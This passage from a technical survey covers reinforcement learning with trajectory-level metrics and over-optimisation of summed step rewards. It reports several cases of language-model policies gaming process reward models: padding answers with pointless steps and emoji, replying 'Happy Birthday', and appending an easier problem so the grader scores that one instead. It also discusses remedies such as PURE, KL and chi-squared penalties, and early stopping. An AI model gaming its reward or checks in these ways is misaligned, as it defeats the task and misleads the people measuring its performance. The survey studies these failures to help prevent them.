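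Ren and Xie's exponential lower bound for the all-steps-succeed metric comes from a task like a combination lock. Each step has two actions, one of them correct, and the score is 1 only if all H actions are correct. The recorded agent acts at random. Two combinations produce identical data unless one of them occurs in it, which has probability at most n·2^(1−H) for n trajectories. The expected shortfall is therefore at least (1 − n·2^(1−H))/4 for some combination. With 20 steps and 100,000 trajectories, that is 0.20. Each correct action occurs in half the episodes, so the shortfall isn't caused by poor coverage of individual steps.

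Ren and Xie use two coefficients to describe which other nonlinear metrics are easier to learn. They assume that the learner is given the formula that combines per-step rewards into the score but doesn't observe the rewards themselves. The algorithm uses this formula instead of a sum to combine its learned rewards, so it avoids the interaction residual.

The first coefficient, κ, is the squared difference between two candidate reward functions' per-step rewards divided by the squared difference between the scores they imply, maximized over all pairs of candidates. A large κ means that very different rewards can produce almost the same scores. In the combination-lock task, κ is at least H·2^(H−1), which is 5,120 for ten steps.

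The second coefficient, χ, is based on the same comparison, but with the critic's one-step targets in place of the scores. It is 1 for an ordinary sum, because a change in a step's reward changes the target by the same amount. For the all-steps-succeed metric, the effect of each reward is multiplied by the probability of succeeding at all later steps. χ is at most 4 if that probability is always at least 0.5, but it can be infinite if the probability can be zero.

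The required number of trajectories grows in proportion to the larger of κH² and χH⁴, apart from factors for coverage and the range of the scores. The guarantee rests on several assumptions besides those for sums. It must be possible to compute the score backwards, one step at a time, as

score from this step on = a(u)·v + b(u),

where u is the current reward and v is the score from the next step on. The multiplier a(u) must lie between 0 and 1, and small changes in u must cause only small changes in a and b. The last assumption is that some reward can account for any value the critic might give a step.

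These assumptions exclude several of the metrics that motivate surrogate rewards, including the maximum and minimum, which can also hide individual rewards completely. For example, if the last step always has the highest reward, the maximum contains no information about the earlier ones. Ren and Xie give another example, in which the episode's score stops growing after the first reward that isn't positive. Rewards of 1, 1 and −1 then give the same score as ten rewards of 0.1, so the learner can't tell a promising run that failed from slow, steady progress.

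### Learning while collecting data

An agent that can gather new data can correct its overestimates by trying the overrated action and seeing the score. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor use this in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020), assuming a finite number of states and a score that is a noisy sum of per-step rewards. The agent counts how often each state-action pair occurs in each episode and estimates the rewards by ridge regression. It then chooses the policy with the highest total of estimated value and a bonus for uncertainty, so it keeps testing policies whose value is still uncertain.

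With S states, A actions and known transition probabilities, the total regret over K episodes is of order SAH√K. The average regret per episode therefore halves when the number of episodes quadruples. Finding the policy with the largest bonus is computationally hard, so Efroni and colleagues also analyse an agent that draws a random reward function from those plausible given the data and follows the best policy for it. This version is practical to compute and can also learn the transitions, but its regret is larger, of order S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K.

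*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that the expected score is a sum. The agent is told only whether each episode succeeded or failed, and the probability of success is σ(w·φ(τ)), where φ(τ) is a known list of features of the whole trajectory, w is an unknown list of weights, and σ is the sigmoid function. The regret again grows as the square root of the number of episodes.

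As in the two-step gamble, the best policy may have to depend on the past, even when w·φ(τ) is a sum over steps. Suppose the sum so far is 3 and the agent can either stop there or gamble on adding or losing 3 with equal probability. Stopping gives a 95% chance of success, and gambling gives 75%. If the sum is −3 instead, stopping gives 5% and gambling gives 25%. An agent trained to maximise the sum would be indifferent between stopping and gambling in both cases.

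This result is consistent with the exponential bound for the all-steps-succeed metric. The regret of Chatterji and colleagues' algorithm also grows with a constant that becomes very large when some outcomes are almost certain, because observing such an outcome reveals little about the weights. Approximating all-steps-succeed with a sigmoid requires large weights, which can make that constant exponential in the number of steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) extends the setting from two verdicts to several grades.

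*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of summed rewards to large or infinite state spaces. Its algorithm needs on the order of C_cov·H³/ε² episodes, multiplied by a term for the complexity of the networks. C_cov, the *coverability*, measures how well a single ideal dataset could cover all policies in the environment. Chen and colleagues scale the total score to between 0 and 1, while Ren and Xie let it go up to H, so the H³ isn't directly comparable with Ren and Xie's H⁴. On the 0-to-1 scale, Ren and Xie's requirement becomes H²/ε².

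Learning from whole-trajectory labels can still take exponentially more episodes than learning from per-step rewards, even when the label is the sum of the rewards and there are only two steps. Chen and colleagues construct a family of two-step problems whose rewards depend on d unknown parameters. About d²/ε² episodes are enough when the learner sees the reward at each step, but the number grows exponentially in d when it sees only the total. The algorithms that succeed with per-step rewards exploit the shape of the reward function, and adding the two rewards hides that shape.

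Chen and colleagues also warn against fitting the reward first and exploring afterwards, which in the worst case may never find a good policy. For example, suppose an agent makes two choices and has tried only (1,1), which scores 0.6, and (0,0), which scores 0.4. A learned reward of 0.3 for each 1 and 0.2 for each 0 fits both scores exactly. The agent therefore repeats (1,1), gets the 0.6 it expected, and has no reason to change the learned reward. But if the true rewards are 0.6 for starting with 1, 0.4 for ending with 0, and nothing otherwise, then (1,0) would score 1.

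Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward and the value function together, favouring pairs that fit the data and predict a high score. In the example, it would try (1,0) or (0,1), and either result would reveal the best choice. Most return-decomposition methods fit the reward first, so they rely on random actions to escape when they get stuck this way.

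## Over-optimisation of the summed reward

Over-optimisation starts when further training still raises the summed surrogate G_θ but lowers the true metric. It differs from ordinary fitting error, which describes a fixed set of trajectories, because training moves the policy towards the trajectories with the highest G_θ. These tend to include the ones G_θ overestimates most.

Many errors in the surrogate never cause the true score to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which the surrogate equals the true score plus a constant and so ranks everything correctly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a surrogate that equals the true score plus independent noise. If the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, the true score rises by half a point on average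 for each extra point of surrogate. More optimisation still helps, but by less than the surrogate predicts. The true score falls only if the errors are concentrated in the behaviour that optimisation favours.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example. A model gives three possible answers with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their surrogate scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Over the model's own answers the two scores have a correlation of 0.88, yet the rare, worst answer has the highest surrogate. Sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest surrogate, a method known as best-of-n, produces the whole curve:

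| Answers sampled | 1 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average surrogate | 0.552 | 0.613 | 0.627 | 0.637 |
| Average true score | 0.743 | 0.844 | 0.734 | 0.466 |

### Small errors at every step

A constant error is harmless if it is added once per trajectory, but if it is added at every step, it can reward the agent for taking longer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and the network gives 0.02 instead of 0 to steps that are true but pointless. If a typical solution in the data has two such steps, the error in its total is 0.04 and the squared error is 0.0016, so the fit looks excellent. But an agent that writes 100 pointless steps collects 2, twice the reward for a correct answer. A discount factor of 0.99 doesn't prevent this, since endless pointless steps still add up to 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. With a fixed episode length, the agent can't add steps, but it can replace useful steps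 with pointless ones.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed this over-optimisation when they trained a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems with PPO. A correct answer received a reward of 5, and a process reward model added a score of up to 1 for each step. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, followed by single words and emoji. These later steps had low but positive scores, so they kept adding to the total, which reached 146.42. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy on the test problems from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the process reward added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data and then kept falling.

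Averaging the step scores changes the incentive but doesn't remove it. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) based 60% of the reward on a process reward model's final verdict and 40% on the fraction of steps that the model marked correct. Splitting easy arithmetic into more steps raises that fraction, and one solution grew from 19 steps early in training to 39 later. Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, which led the policy to put entire solutions into one step.

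Repetition also appears outside maths. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques similar to those of human reviewers. Late in training, the model repeated the same critiques, so its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

### PURE and minimum-form credit

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes over-optimisation to summing rewards across steps. People choosing among finished answers with a process reward model usually score each answer by its worst step, but reinforcement learning adds up the step rewards. The paper's method, PURE, trains the policy on the minimum step reward instead.

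If step w has the lowest score, every step up to and including w gets that score as its credit, and every later step gets 0. For example, take three steps, the second of which is wrong:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 (wrong) | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Credit under the sum | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Credit under the minimum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Before subtracting a baseline, the sum encourages even the wrong step, because a good one follows it.

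PURE doesn't need a new learning algorithm. It multiplies each score by a softmax weight that is larger for lower scores,

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T),

and then adds up the r*_i as usual. As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step gets all the weight and the sum becomes the minimum. In the example, the transformed rewards total −0.04 at T = 1 and −0.50 at T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments. At that temperature, extra steps can still help a little. If the worst step scores 0.3, adding 100 steps that score 0.9 raises the total from about 0.3 to 0.42, whereas a plain sum would rise by 90.

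This way of assigning the minimum has a flaw when all scores are positive. Suppose the first step scores 0.5 and the second could score 0.9 or 0.3. A second step that scores 0.9 comes after the minimum and gets 0 credit, while one that scores 0.3 becomes the new minimum and gets 0.3, so the worse step earns more. The telescoped rewards from the section on exact rewriting would rank them correctly, giving 0 to the better step and −0.2 to the worse one.

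Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 human judgements of steps in maths solutions. They then trained three base models on roughly 8,000 problems with three kinds of reward: a check of the final answer, the process reward alone, or the process reward plus the answer check on a tenth of the problems. The table shows average accuracy over five maths benchmarks, and all results with a process reward use the minimum form.

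| Base model | Before training | Answer check | Process reward | Process reward and 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

With the ordinary sum, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score had dropped to around 30, well below the untrained model. Training also collapsed when the summed reward included the answer checks. The minimum form stayed stable for over 200 steps and reached the same accuracy as the answer check in about 30% as many steps. Both forms used the same process reward model, so this is the most direct evidence that summation can make a usable step reward harmful.

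The best run averaged 53.3%, but most of its lead comes from its 82.5% on AMC23, a set of only 40 problems where the other two rewards reached 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the three rewards average 45.3%, 45.4% and 46.0%. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show how performance changed afterwards.

In the runs with only a process reward, the minimum form also led to reward hacking, meaning high reward for behaviour that nobody wanted. It set in at step 270 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and every experiment of this kind eventually had the problem. Cheng and colleagues describe three types:

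- *Thinking without solving.* Planning steps got higher scores than solution steps, so under the sum the model learned to plan and never solve the problem.
- *One enormous step.* This came from a baseline that penalised answers with more steps.
- *No steps at all.* The model answered "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or wrote nothing. The process reward model scores each step without knowing whether anything follows, so it gave these answers high scores.

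The third type is a weakness of the minimum itself. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so the safest answer is a single harmless step.

A final collapse, in a run on Qwen2.5-7B with doubled process rewards, also involved the answer checker. A few long, highly repetitive answers happened to end correctly, and the checker marked them as right. Accuracy crashed within five gradient steps. Giving zero reward to answers flagged by a repetition detector barely helped, because the model produced other kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

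### Measured over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements in 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, smaller proxy models learned from the labels, and a policy then optimised the proxy. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

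- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels reduced the decline. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy didn't over-optimise sooner.

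Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Drift beyond about log M therefore brings little benefit and risks over-optimisation, and 500 times as many comparisons justify only about 6 more units of KL. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best gain fitted √log M closely, though log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. The tests selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so the law still needs testing on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

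The same pattern appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains language models on scores from rubrics, checklists of what an answer should contain. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising, reaching 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same decline in methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model, sometimes before training completes one pass through the data.

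A single average can hide over-optimisation. In the robot experiments of *CriticHack* (2026), overall task success rose while one type of failure became more common. In a drawer task, a published success detector signalled success more often when the robot handled the wrong object than when it completed the task.

### Why the true score turns down

People often explain these curves by *Goodhart's law*, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it geometrically. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. Each per-step reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and training moves the policy in the surrogate's direction.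 If the angle between the surrogate's direction and the true reward's is less than 90°, both rewards rise at first. When the policy reaches a face of the polytope, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

Suppose a robot has a 100-minute shift, in which a delivery takes 10 minutes and greeting a customer takes 3. The true reward is the number of deliveries, but the surrogate assigns 0.6 to each delivery and 0.8 to each greeting. If the robot starts idle and follows the steepest increase in the surrogate, it adds both deliveries and greetings until the shift is full, with about 7 deliveries and 9.5 greetings. After that, it can raise the surrogate only by replacing deliveries with greetings, and it ends with 33 greetings and no deliveries.

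Karwowski and colleagues tested surrogate rewards at varying distances from the true reward in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. So optimising an imperfect surrogate often causes no such drop, at least in small problems.

This account assumes that the true objective is itself a per-step reward. A non-additive metric can start to fall without the policy reaching any boundary. In the matching game from the section on refitting, the score starts to fall when each action has a probability of one half, in the middle of the policy space, because the slope of the metric itself changes sign there.

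*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, usually the one the designer had in mind or used to collect data. A surrogate counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the base policy's states and actions. It is hackable if some policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base policy. This test is stricter than checking whether the true reward has fallen from its peak. In the three-answer example, the true score peaks at four samples, but hacking in this sense starts only when the score drops below the original 0.743, which has happened by 20 samples.

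They also prove a lower bound on the improvement. With r as the correlation and both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [surrogate gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions have moved from the base policy's. In the three-answer example, a policy that always gives the best answer has a χ² of about 1. The bound guarantees it a gain of 0.55 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 1.0. A policy that always gives the rare answer has a χ² of 49, and the bound drops to −2.4, close to the actual change of −2.2.

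### What the remedies fix and what they cost

*Refreshing the reward.* Refitting r_θ (covered in an earlier section) corrects overestimates on the answers the policy now produces, but it requires a steady supply of new scores. It is especially important for models that predict success from a partial answer. As Gao and colleagues note in their work on prefix values, the chance of success depends on the policy that completes the answer, so the right prediction changes during training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains. Refitting must also happen often enough, since PURE's last collapse took only five gradient steps and refitting every 50 steps would probably have been too late.

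*Limiting drift.* A KL penalty keeps the policy near the data on which the reward is accurate, but it also reduces the gains. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty worked much like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Gao, Xu and colleagues used a KL penalty throughout their experiments, but it did not prevent the 146-point answer. One likely reason is that once a text has started to repeat itself, the reference model also assigns high probability to further repetition, so each repeat adds reward with almost no penalty.

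Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising the χ² divergence between the states and actions that the two policies visit. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, small changes in each insulin dose barely increased a penalty on individual actions but added up to dangerous glucose levels. The table shows each policy's true reward, in thousands, at its best penalty strength.

| | Glucose control | Traffic control |
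|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −2.28 |
| Surrogate, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −0.93 |

The method needs an additional network to estimate the divergence, and choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward. For chatbots that give a single answer, penalising divergence in visits is equivalent to penalising divergence in actions, so only the switch from KL to χ² matters. That switch produced a small gain (16.94 with χ² against 16.81 with KL).

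*Pessimism and ensembles.* Separately trained reward models often disagree about unfamiliar trajectories, and a cautious agent can use the lowest estimate or avoid trajectories on which the models disagree. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) goes further and trains the policy against every surrogate that correlates well enough with the true reward. It also describes averaging the weights of several reward models, which takes less computation and smooths out their individual errors. Pessimism requires extra computation and makes the agent miss some good but unfamiliar behaviour. With non-additive metrics, it can also miss errors that all the models share. If every member of an ensemble is a sum of per-step rewards fitted to the same data, they all have the same interaction residual, so in game A from the earlier sections they would agree on the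 wrong trajectory.

*Bounding or differencing the step rewards.* Gao, Xu and colleagues tried two simple changes. *Clip* replaces a step's score p with min(p − η, 0), where η is a threshold, so steps scoring at least η get zero and lower-scoring steps get a negative reward. *Delta* gives step k the reward p_k − p_{k+1}, and the last step gets only the correctness reward. The differences telescope to the first step's score, so extra steps can't raise the total.

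Delta nevertheless gives the policy a learning signal at every step. The rewards from step k onwards add up to p_k plus the correctness reward, and PPO uses this sum to evaluate step k. The sum excludes the matching −p_k, which is part of the previous step's reward. PPO with Delta therefore evaluates each step by its own score and doesn't follow the gradient of the telescoped total.

Clip and Delta together gave an accuracy of 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for correctness alone and 11.2% for the raw step scores. With both applied, the process reward therefore added only 0.8 percentage points to correctness alone. Two common alternatives, a length penalty and division by length, did worse. Both scored a correct solution above the original when Gao, Xu and colleagues repeated its last sentence enough times.

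One remedy is to mix the true metric into the reward. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems helped PURE avoid empty answers, and such checks are easy to add if some problems already have answers. But the summed version still failed with them, and Gao, Xu and colleagues rewarded correctness on every problem and their model still produced pointless steps. If the surrogate's total has no limit, it can outweigh any fixed reward for success, so mixing seems to work only once the surrogate is bounded.

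The most dependable check is to score new episodes from the current policy with the true metric at regular intervals, saving the policy each time, then stop when the score declines and keep the best policy. The true metric isn't used for training, so this needs only enough episodes to detect a decline. Stopping at the peak doesn't improve the surrogate, however, so it forgoes any gains that a better surrogate might allow. Choosing the best of many checkpoints also favours those that scored well by chance, so the final score should come from fresh episodes.

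Karwowski and colleagues propose a stopping rule for when nobody can measure the true reward. The rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the true reward and the surrogate, and it stops optimisation when the surrogate is rising too slowly to guarantee that the true reward is rising too. It prevented every decline in their experiments but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee doesn't apply to a non-additive metric, because such a metric has no single direction.

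### When the true metric is also a proxy

A worst-step score or a Sharpe ratio takes almost no time to compute once an episode is over, so there is no good reason to train on the surrogate without also tracking the metric. Over-optimisation is easy to see by plotting G_θ and R(τ) for new episodes throughout training and finding the point where they separate. Plotting the number of steps also helps, because step counts rose along with the reward in the experiments on pointless steps and step inflation.

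The plot is much less reassuring when R is itself a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the "true" reward for their chatbot, and found that a policy could hack that too with enough optimisation. Rahman and colleagues rewarded answers that agreed with the majority of 16 attempts. For 150 steps, this worked about as well as checking the answers, but then the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time. In another run, the policy appended an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The reward model graded that problem instead, so the training reward reached its maximum while test accuracy fell to nearly zero.

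In such cases the check has to rely on a measure not used in training, such as test problems with known answers, the simulator's record of which object the robot moved, or a person reading the highest-scoring episodes. Even a small sample can be enough to reveal an obvious failure, such as "Happy Birthday" being the highest-rated solution to a maths problem.
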